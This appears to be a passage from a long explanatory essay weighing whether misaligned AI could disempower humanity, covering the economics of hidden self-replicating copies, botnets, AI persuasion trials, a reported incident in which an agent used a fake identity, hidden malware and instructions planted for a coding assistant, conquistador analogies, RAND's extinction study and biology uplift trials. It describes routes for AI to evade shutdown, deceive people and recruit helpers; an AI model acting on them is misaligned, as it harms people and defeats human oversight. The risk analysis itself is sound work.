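| $1,500 | 25% | 0.90 | About 280 |
| $3,000 | 25% | 1.35 | About 37,000 |

If each copy earns $1,500 a month, people would have to shut down about 17% of the copies each month to stop the population from growing. If each earns $3,000, they would have to shut down 44%. A copy that earns less than its server costs can't keep running, even if nobody is looking for it.

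The table assumes that revenue per copy stays the same as the population grows, which is unlikely. Copies with the same skills would compete for the same freelance jobs or try to rob the same kinds of victim. In the 10% case, growth would stop once competition had cut revenue per copy from $1,500 to about $1,280.

It also assumes that shutdowns happen at a steady rate. Copies of one model may rent servers in the same way or reuse the same trick to pass identity checks, so a company that learned to recognize one copy might find most of the others. A population growing by 8% a month would take about two and a half years to recover from a purge that removed 90% of it.

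However, a purge would tend to leave the copies that are hardest to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies better at avoiding detection or earning money would replace the rest. This could make the population harder to control over time, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. It would happen only if copies differed and passed their differences on. Copies that start with the same weights could come to differ by running on different software, following different instructions or retraining themselves.

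An AI that spreads by hijacking devices hardly needs money. If people clean half of the infected devices each month, each remaining device has to infect one more to keep the population level. If they clean 90%, each has to infect nine more. Few people check their televisions for unauthorised software, so cheap devices may stay infected for a long time. The best machines for running an AI are usually the hardest to keep control of, because they are in data centres, where staff and electricity bills make the owner more likely to notice an infection.

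### Amodei's warning about the internet

Amodei gave a much more alarming forecast in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the passage at length. He described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as "a fanatically devoted collective" and said that a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet". He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

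A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Criminals have used botnets for decades to send spam and to overwhelm websites with traffic. Amodei was describing what a swarm might be able to do by some time between March and September 2027, and did not claim that one would. He was also arguing for slower development. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

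Several experts objected to the phrase "the entire internet". In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the internet consists of many networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems, and has "no central switch to flip". This is a strong objection to a literal takeover, but an attacker could do enormous harm without controlling every router. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

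Computing power is a more serious obstacle. An ordinary botnet costs its operator very little once it has infected a device, because the malicious program is small, but an AI botnet also has to run a model. If it uses a company's model, the company can monitor it and cut it off. If it uses an open model, it has to find the computing power itself. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that advanced chips are scarce and AI agents would need human help to get many more of them.

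Anthropic's October experiments were partly an answer to this objection. They suggest that hijacked household devices could supply the computing power, so the AI may be less constrained than Lee thought. But they also show that it would be a fairly small model running slowly. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, and that Anthropic's post contained more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because an AI that improvised its own attacks and didn't depend on a central service might leave defenders with no single place to shut it down.

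Greg Notch of the security company Expel complained that people can invent any number of disasters if they don't have to explain how each one would happen. That complaint was fair in September, when Amodei gave few details. Amodei's main example was also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards. Anthropic's later post explained some of the missing steps, but not how an AI would get from a simplified test network to most of the world's computers.

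Derek Banks, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security, argued in SC Media's *Trump pushes back on Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown* that AI agents use methods human hackers already know, faster and on a larger scale, rather than inventing new kinds of attack. This makes defence easier to plan, because the familiar precautions still work, but Banks also says that organizations have neglected those precautions for years.

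There was much more agreement about smaller disasters. Diana Kelley, security chief of Noma Security, called a takeover of the whole internet "a huge leap" but thought badly controlled agents could credibly run large botnets and do substantial damage. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said something similar to CBS News. Some people on both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Amodei's company sells AI models, and several of the security experts work for companies that sell protection against attacks.

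The forecast therefore looks too strong if it means control of every network, but reasonable if it means a very large botnet that is hard to remove. Even the botnet would require an AI that can find and keep computing power outside the laboratory, and nobody has publicly demonstrated this ability.

### What a hidden population would lack

Even the $500 billion in damage that Amodei describes would fall well short of disempowerment. It is less than half a percent of the world's annual economic output, and people have recovered from far more expensive disasters.

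The 37,000 copies in the last row of the growth table would together earn about $1.3 billion a year before paying for their servers. That is a lot for a criminal group, but the United States spends more on its military in a single day. Drug cartels have had large incomes, loyal members and weapons for decades, and although some control towns or corrupt officials, none governs a major country.

Secrecy also limits what the copies can do. A hidden population can save money, collect passwords and wait. If it uses them to cut off a city's electricity or threaten a minister, people learn that it exists and start looking for it, and they would have AI of their own to help. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) counts comparably powerful AIs on humanity's side among the tools for fighting back. Such AIs would help most against small models on household devices,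 which would be weaker than the best models in company data centres.

Hidden copies could still make a takeover easier. They would survive if a developer shut down its own servers, and they could pay for research or for an "AI headquarters" like the one Karnofsky describes. A large population of copies might also be impossible to remove completely, so people would have to live with the threat for years.

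However many servers an AI rented, it would still lack the authority to command soldiers, pass laws or run a power station, because that authority comes with holding a particular position. It might get around some of this by breaking into the systems that carry orders, but officers can telephone each other to check whether an order is genuine. To govern anything openly, the copies would need to get some of the people in these positions to cooperate, by paying, frightening, deceiving or persuading them.

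## Persuading and recruiting people

Even an AI whose only goal was to stay hidden would need people to own the building that houses its servers, sign the electricity contract and replace failed parts. Almost any attack would require more help, because people also run the laboratories and factories and command the soldiers.

Paying people is the simplest way for an AI to get their help, since most of the work is ordinary and few tradesmen ask about a customer's long-term plans. But a paid helper may leave when the money stops or someone offers more, and will want a lot of money for work that could lead to prison.

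People who have been persuaded to help an AI have their own reason to continue. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky suggests that AIs might honestly promise to treat their allies better once the AIs are in charge. A recruit would have to believe that the AIs will win and that they will keep a promise no court could enforce.

Deceived helpers misunderstand what their work is for. Karnofsky imagines people manufacturing robots without knowing that AIs could later take control of the robots. The AI doesn't have to persuade these workers of anything, because they already want to build robots. They don't need to be loyal to the AI, and they know no secret that they could reveal.

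Threats can work on people who would refuse money, but they also give the victim a reason to call the police. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* describes a mild case of intimidation. After the volunteer developer Scott Shambaugh rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published an article accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy. It later apologized. The article came too late to threaten Shambaugh, but it may make other volunteers more hesitant to reject an agent's code.

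### Trials against debaters and canvassers

Researchers have measured persuasion much more carefully than payment, deception or threats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AIs and humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

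The AIs were commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, and beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
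| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row uses the AI's result in the coached debaters' own experiment, which was slightly above its average.)

The humans had good reason to try hard. The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

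The AI was also better at winning over people who had initially disagreed with a proposal. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

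Most of the AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

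This result fits well with the argument that misaligned AI could disempower humanity at human level. The AI was about as persuasive per word as a very good human debater, and it won because it could produce far more words. It could also hold thousands of such conversations at once, which no human debater can do.

### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the year before, had already linked persuasion to the volume of information. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues and compared eight instructions for how to argue. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were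 less effective.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, even when the model was given the person's age, politics and reasons for their view. This weakens Sotala's example of a program that estimated personality from Facebook "likes". Model size also mattered less than many people expected. The researchers predicted that ten times as much training compute would add 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage.

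The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims didn't seem to be the cause of the persuasiveness, since one model made more of them when told to invent information but became no more persuasive. Listeners offer little protection against false claims, because participants in the 2026 trials were largely unable to tell when their partner was making them.

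An AI that has escaped with little computing power might still be very persuasive if it had a second model to help choose its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained such a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open model with 8 billion parameters moved opinion by about 9 points instead of about 6, as much as one version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that even people with limited resources could build a highly persuasive AI. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so the whole system was not small, and an escaped AI would have to get hold of something similar.

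### From an opinion to loyalty

Participants risked nothing by moving a slider on a questionnaire, and they had only just been given the £1. Someone who hid servers for a rogue AI could lose their job or their freedom. They would also have to keep hiding the servers for months, while friends, journalists and the police gave them reasons to stop.

The effects in the trials faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect on donations about four and a half months after the donation conversations. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

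People may also be harder to persuade on questions they care about. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with an AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. The conversations were shorter than in the British trials, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but switching candidates is still a much smaller step than joining a conspiracy.

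These trials may underestimate how well an AI could recruit people. Cults and armed groups usually take months, rather than 14 minutes, to win a recruit, and they start by asking for small favours. An AI could talk to the same person every day for a year, but Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow.

An AI also needs to win over only a small minority of people. Suppose one person in 100,000 would knowingly help a rogue AI. An AI that approached 100 million people would then find 1,000 helpers, enough to be very useful. But if even one in 1,000 of the people it approached reported it, there would be 100,000 reports, or 100 for every recruit. It would do better to sound people out in innocent conversations first, as human recruiters do, and make the real request only to the most promising.

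### Fake identities and an open-source maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to trick a stranger into approving a piece of code during hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The institute ran seven models on simulated networks 122 times, with internet access and without the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

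The most serious case involved myNetwork, a free program for scanning networks. As SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains, the agent wrongly believed that infecting this program would give it control of a computer in its test. It proposed a change containing hidden malware, but the program's maintainer had to approve the change before it could be added.

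Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his CV, noticed the malware and posted a public warning about it (Reuters, 2026). The agent insisted that the change was harmless and edited the code to hide what it had done. It then opened a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to say that she had checked the code and wanted the maintainer to accept it.

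Demir thought both accounts belonged to humans and began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer agreed and rejected the change. The agent had also emailed malicious downloads to the maintainer and another developer, and hidden instructions where the maintainer's AI coding assistant might read them.

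The attempt failed, but it shows how little an AI may need from a person. The maintainer only had to click a button, and didn't have to like AI, take a risk or keep a secret. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Demir wasn't part of the project, and if he had found an internship that summer, the maintainer might have had to judge the code alone, with two apparently helpful users recommending it.

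The agent also lost little by failing. If one maintainer in 200 would accept such a change, an AI that tried 1,000 projects could expect five successes. It would probably get fewer, because other maintainers would learn from each public failure. GitHub, the site that hosts the project, suspended the fake accounts.

The test is weaker evidence of what an AI would do in ordinary use. In some runs, incorrect instructions led agents to believe they could not finish the task by permitted means, although agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too. The institute also doesn't know to what extent the agent realized it was dealing with real people.

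### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

History offers some examples of small groups that recruited much larger ones. Daniel Kokotajlo collected three in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for the research project AI Impacts. He was answering the intuition that an AI would need a large share of the world's power before it could take over the rest.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, planning to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. After a revolt drove the Spaniards out of the capital, Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors who resented Aztec rule. Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that won. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

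Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor, and the Spaniards then governed through local puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better, and were more experienced in this kind of strategy and diplomacy. He suggests that an AI takeover might likewise be a war of "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers", in which the advisers gradually become the rulers. The AIs would use the people who obeyed them to suppress those who didn't. An AI would then not need an army of robots or the ability to persuade everyone.

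Disease is the most common objection. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a history textbook, says smallpox helped Cortés take the capital as much as military resources and strategy did. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that the defenders still fought hard, and that Afonso had no such help. Even if nine in ten Aztecs had died, the survivors would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. But an epidemic also kills commanders and ruins harvests, so a society that loses most of its people loses an even larger share of its strength. Kokotajlo later read more history and said in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

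Disease makes the American cases weaker evidence for the power of a modest advantage. An AI in a similar position would have to wait for a disaster or cause one. Afonso's case doesn't have this problem, but he wanted ports rather than whole empires, which is far less than ruling the world.

The invaders also relied on existing divisions. The city of Tlaxcala had been considering rebellion against the Aztecs before it joined Cortés, and Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war. Such divisions are common today, and a government losing a war might well accept an AI's help, but only if it considered the AI less dangerous than its enemy. Tlaxcala had never seen what happened to Spain's allies on the mainland, whereas people today have had decades of books and films about machines that turn on their makers. An AI might therefore do better to pose as a human adviser or work through a person its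 allies already trusted.

Help from home mattered too, although Kokotajlo points out that it never amounted to a whole nation at war. Afonso received reinforcements from Portugal. Cortés got his by accident, when he defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him and took in the survivors. Claiming to represent a powerful king probably made people more willing to listen to Cortés and Pizarro. An AI's reinforcements would be copies of itself, which it could create quickly if it had the hardware, but people could try to cut off the supply.

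Kokotajlo argues that he did not pick only the winners, since all three conquerors came from the same small region within a few decades. But he found Afonso by looking for a third success, and a search for failures would have found some too. For example, Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that Cortés defeated, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico.

A commenter on the essay suggested that such takeovers are so rare now because powerful states would punish them and there is less to gain. News also travels faster. Pizarro could copy Cortés's trick of seizing an emperor because the Incas apparently hadn't heard of it. An AI that tried to take over one country today would alert every other government within hours.

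### Leaks and precautions

Human conspiracies tend to leak, and the risk grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each member has a 1% chance of exposing the plot in a given year, a plot with 100 members has a 37% chance of staying secret that year, and one with 500 has less than a 1% chance. An AI that had to recruit thousands of knowing accomplices before it struck would probably be discovered.

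The AI can avoid much of this by telling people very little. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were building an atomic bomb. Soviet spies found out, but the public didn't until the United States used it. An AI conspiracy could be even more secretive, because its planners might all be copies of one model, and none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack reported the others. But people who don't know about a plot can still notice that something is wrong, as Demir did.

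Institutions can also make it harder to exploit one trusting person. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that the myNetwork incident led security specialists to warn against approvals that depend on a single person's judgement. If a reviewer wrongly accepts one malicious change in 20, two independent reviewers would both accept only one in 400. But two reviewers who both trust "Lena Brandt", or who both ask the same AI for advice, are not independent and are not much better than one. Many free programs also have only one volunteer to check changes.

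Mass persuasion is harder to guard against, but it also faces limits that don't depend on anyone's precautions. According to the 2025 study, people are unlikely to hold long political conversations with an AI unless someone pays them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that websites can demand proof of identity, and that people may learn to dismiss arguments they know an AI has written, though so far labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive. An AI that ran inside a popular chatbot would already have an audience, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. A lasting shift of even two points could decide a close election, but a campaign on that scale would leave millions of saved conversations for researchers and journalists to compare.

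Leaks and precautions are therefore most effective against a plan that needs thousands of people to knowingly fight for an AI. They are much less effective against a plan that needs a few dozen people, each with ordinary reasons, to rent a building, deliver equipment or approve a change to a program.

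## RAND's study of nuclear war, pandemics and geoengineering

A few dozen helpers with weapons of mass destruction could do damage that would otherwise take an army. In 2025, a three-person team at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could use such means to kill every human.

Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues were sceptical of the risk, so their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction, nor a disaster that left a few thousand survivors, because even so few people could eventually revive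 the species.

### Nuclear war

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. People live in too many places for the warheads to hit everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

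An AI would also have to get the weapons launched. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the report says this might happen:

- A government deliberately gives AI a part in decisions about nuclear weapons.
- An AI deceives the people who make those decisions, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data.
- An AI breaks into the control systems at a time when safeguards are weak.

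Deception requires the least access. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty decided it was a false alarm. An AI that faked such a warning would have to fool people who know that these systems make mistakes. It might succeed, but the resulting war, though terrible, would not cause extinction.

### Pandemics

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill all but one person in about 1.6 million.

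The RAND team thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be people who isolated themselves once they understood what was happening. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about 11,000 people, prevented Covid-19 from spreading within the country until late 2022, and a much deadlier disease would give people a stronger reason to stay isolated. The AI would have to find every such community and kill its members in some other way.

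The AI would have to do this while the world's power stations and data centres were losing their staff. RAND's researchers say the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. They could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

### Deliberate warming

The team concluded that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can also make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

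The RAND team calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible disproof of its hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

The AI would have to hide an enormous industry. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned industrial gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They took several years to notice the rise, but an AI that released 300 million tonnes over ten years would emit more than 2,000 times as much annually. Even if it stored the gas and released it all at once, the factories would still need raw materials, electricity and thousands of workers, and they would have to run for years without an inspector questioning their purpose.

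### What an AI would need

RAND's team identified four things an AI would need in any of the three scenarios. It must aim to cause extinction, and it must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants. It must persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide its actions for long enough. It must also be able to keep running without human maintainers, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed. Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail.

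The report concludes that extinction is not plausible unless someone intends it, and that anyone who did would have to overcome "significant constraints". Vermeer calls causing extinction immensely challenging but does not think it absurd to say that AI could kill everyone one day.

Combining the methods would make human extinction easier to cause. According to the report, a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where survivors had gathered. A small surviving population could also die out in a later natural disaster that a larger one would have withstood. The results for each method alone are therefore less reassuring. But an AI that used several methods would have to gain control of several kinds of weapon, and its nuclear strikes might destroy the equipment it ran on.

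Superintelligence is not among the four requirements, and an AI could meet some of them through its resources rather than exceptional intelligence. An AI of roughly human ability that ran a fully automated economy might be more dangerous in this respect than a much more intelligent one that depended on people for electricity.

### Disempowerment requires less killing

An AI that wanted power could do without several of the things RAND's team thought extinction would require:

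| Requirement | For extinction | For disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Everyone's death | Control, or something that control would help the AI get |
| Physical systems | Enough to kill people everywhere | Enough to make a threat believable |
| Persuasion and secrecy | Until people can no longer stop the killing | Until the AI is strong enough to act openly |
| Running without people | Necessary | Unnecessary if people keep working for the AI |

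The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, made this its main criticism of the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It says that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population.

The criticism is right about what conquerors usually do, but the percentage is misleading. German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. German bombing then killed more than 40,000 people in Britain by mid-1941, about 0.09% of the population, and Britain did not surrender. It still had an air force and a navy, and the sea separated it from the German army. An AI that killed 0.01% of humanity, about 800,000 people, might frighten governments into obeying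 it or unite them against it, depending on what they thought it could do next.

People could also regain power later, as the Dutch did in 1945 with the help of foreign armies. If an AI controlled the whole world, no foreign army could help, but the AI would still have to keep billions of people from rebelling.

Weapons of mass destruction are better at deterring an attack than at forcing people to obey. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe. North Korea's much smaller arsenal helps protect its government from invasion but doesn't let it rule its neighbours. An AI with a few such weapons might therefore be able to protect the kind of headquarters Karnofsky describes, but it would need more to govern everyone else.

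Biological weapons could give an AI an unusual advantage, because it cannot catch a disease. A human government that threatens to release a pathogen also endangers its own people. But an AI that needs people to run its power stations would be endangering workers it depends on, which is why Sotala called a pandemic a poor weapon for such an AI. If people knew about this dependence, they might not believe the AI's threats. The danger would grow as the AI came to need fewer workers.

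An AI might instead rely on a catastrophe to leave governments too weak to resist it. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than Sotala's threshold of ten million for a catastrophic risk. Yet governments kept control, and most gained new emergency powers. A far worse pandemic could bring governments down, but the AI would then have to rebuild what it needed in a ruined world, perhaps while survivors were attacking its servers.

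### Criticism of RAND's method

The Existential Risk Observatory also argues that RAND's team was trying to guess what something vastly smarter than themselves would do, and that such an AI would not be limited to three methods. This is a reasonable objection to using the study as evidence that a superintelligence could not kill everyone. It matters less for human-level AI, because people should also be able to think of the methods it would use. Even so, three scenarios cannot cover everything a large population of skilled people might attempt.

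One commenter on the article defended RAND, saying that it had deliberately limited its study to extinction and was not trying to reassure anyone about nuclear war. The Observatory replied that AI takeover and extinction are connected, because an AI that had permanently taken control could cause extinction later, with no need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, for example, as governments have done in past genocides.

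The best argument against treating RAND's finding as reassurance is that the four requirements describe how hard it is to kill everyone while people are still free to resist. An AI that took power first would no longer have to hide, and it could make people build the machines that would eventually replace them. In that case, the likelihood of extinction depends mainly on the likelihood of a takeover, which RAND did not try to estimate.

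The critics and RAND's team also differ over how an AI would act in the physical world. The Observatory says RAND assumes the AI would need capable robots in the pandemic scenario and overlooks that it could hire people. But The Sociable says the report allows for either robots or human help. Robots would matter most near the end of the scenario, when few people were left to hire.

Vermeer partly answers the complaint about scope in his article by saying that the team was interested "only in a complete wipeout of our species". Other work at RAND covers lesser disasters. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight that could have catastrophic consequences, and calls the risk increasingly plausible. Vermeer also co-wrote *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on four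 runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played senior American officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee and had to recommend how the government should respond.

The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes a panel discussion in which RAND researchers disagreed about the danger. Two said that AI was not currently an irreversible threat, partly because humans are so resilient. Two others thought it did threaten humanity's future, and pointed out that AI could do catastrophic harm to societies without causing extinction.

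### How much AI helps a beginner

Of RAND's three scenarios, pandemics have prompted the most research on what AI adds. Most of it measures whether AI helps people do things they could not do alone, which developers call "uplift".

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and set them five tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' usual filters against dangerous biological questions switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and were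 told what to achieve but not how.

Few people completed the core sequence of three tasks: 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

Because there were so few successes, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. People with AI got further through most of the tasks and learned to grow cells about six days sooner.

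The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected AI to raise completion of the core sequence from 18.8% to 40.4%. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

The participants' behaviour helps to explain why AI made so little difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and a beginner may not notice such a mistake. Two-fifths of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to it.

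The benefit was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though they were still wrong more than four times out of five. The paper describes the improvement as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

The researchers who ran the laboratory trial tested AI models from mid-2025, and they warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its finding does not contradict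 the trial, because it concerns people with money and expertise and the trial tested beginners.

### An AI that uses laboratories and helpers

A misaligned AI that wanted a biological weapon would have the knowledge that a beginner asking AI for help lacks, but it would need people or robots to do the physical work. The laboratory trial shows how hard it is to turn written advice into skilled work, which would matter to an AI if its helpers were beginners. The trial provides little evidence about an AI that could use robots or hire trained scientists.

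AI has already outscored virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The best model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while the virologists scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

AI can also direct some laboratory equipment. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do practical biology on a computer, including writing programs for laboratory robots. Every agent tested did better than the median human expert. In three experiments, a robot followed a program written by one of OpenAI's models and assembled the intended DNA. In another system, AI controlled a two-armed robot that looked after living cells about as well as people do.

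These were limited tasks in laboratories that people had prepared and stocked with materials, and people could repair the robots if something broke. Chan and colleagues write in their biosecurity review that no published study has shown AI taking a new human pathogen from design to a successful laboratory test. Even that would be a long way from a weapon that could threaten a whole society.

An AI would not need its own laboratory to try to cause a pandemic. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) discusses commercial laboratories that customers use over the internet, so someone can design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another. Researchers have proposed that these companies check who their customers are. Companies that make DNA to order also screen requests for dangerous sequences, although AI may be able to design sequences that their checks don't recognize.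 These checks work against human terrorists as well as AIs, and an AI posing as a customer would have to pass them for every order.

Hiring trained people would get around the beginners' lack of skill, but it would also give more people a chance to discover the plan. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and ample money, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and police then arrested its leaders. A capable AI might have helped the cult correct its scientific mistakes. But the cult's members were willing to kill, whereas an AI would have to find people like them or trick ordinary scientists into doing dangerous work unknowingly.

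## Whether AI could defeat or take over an army

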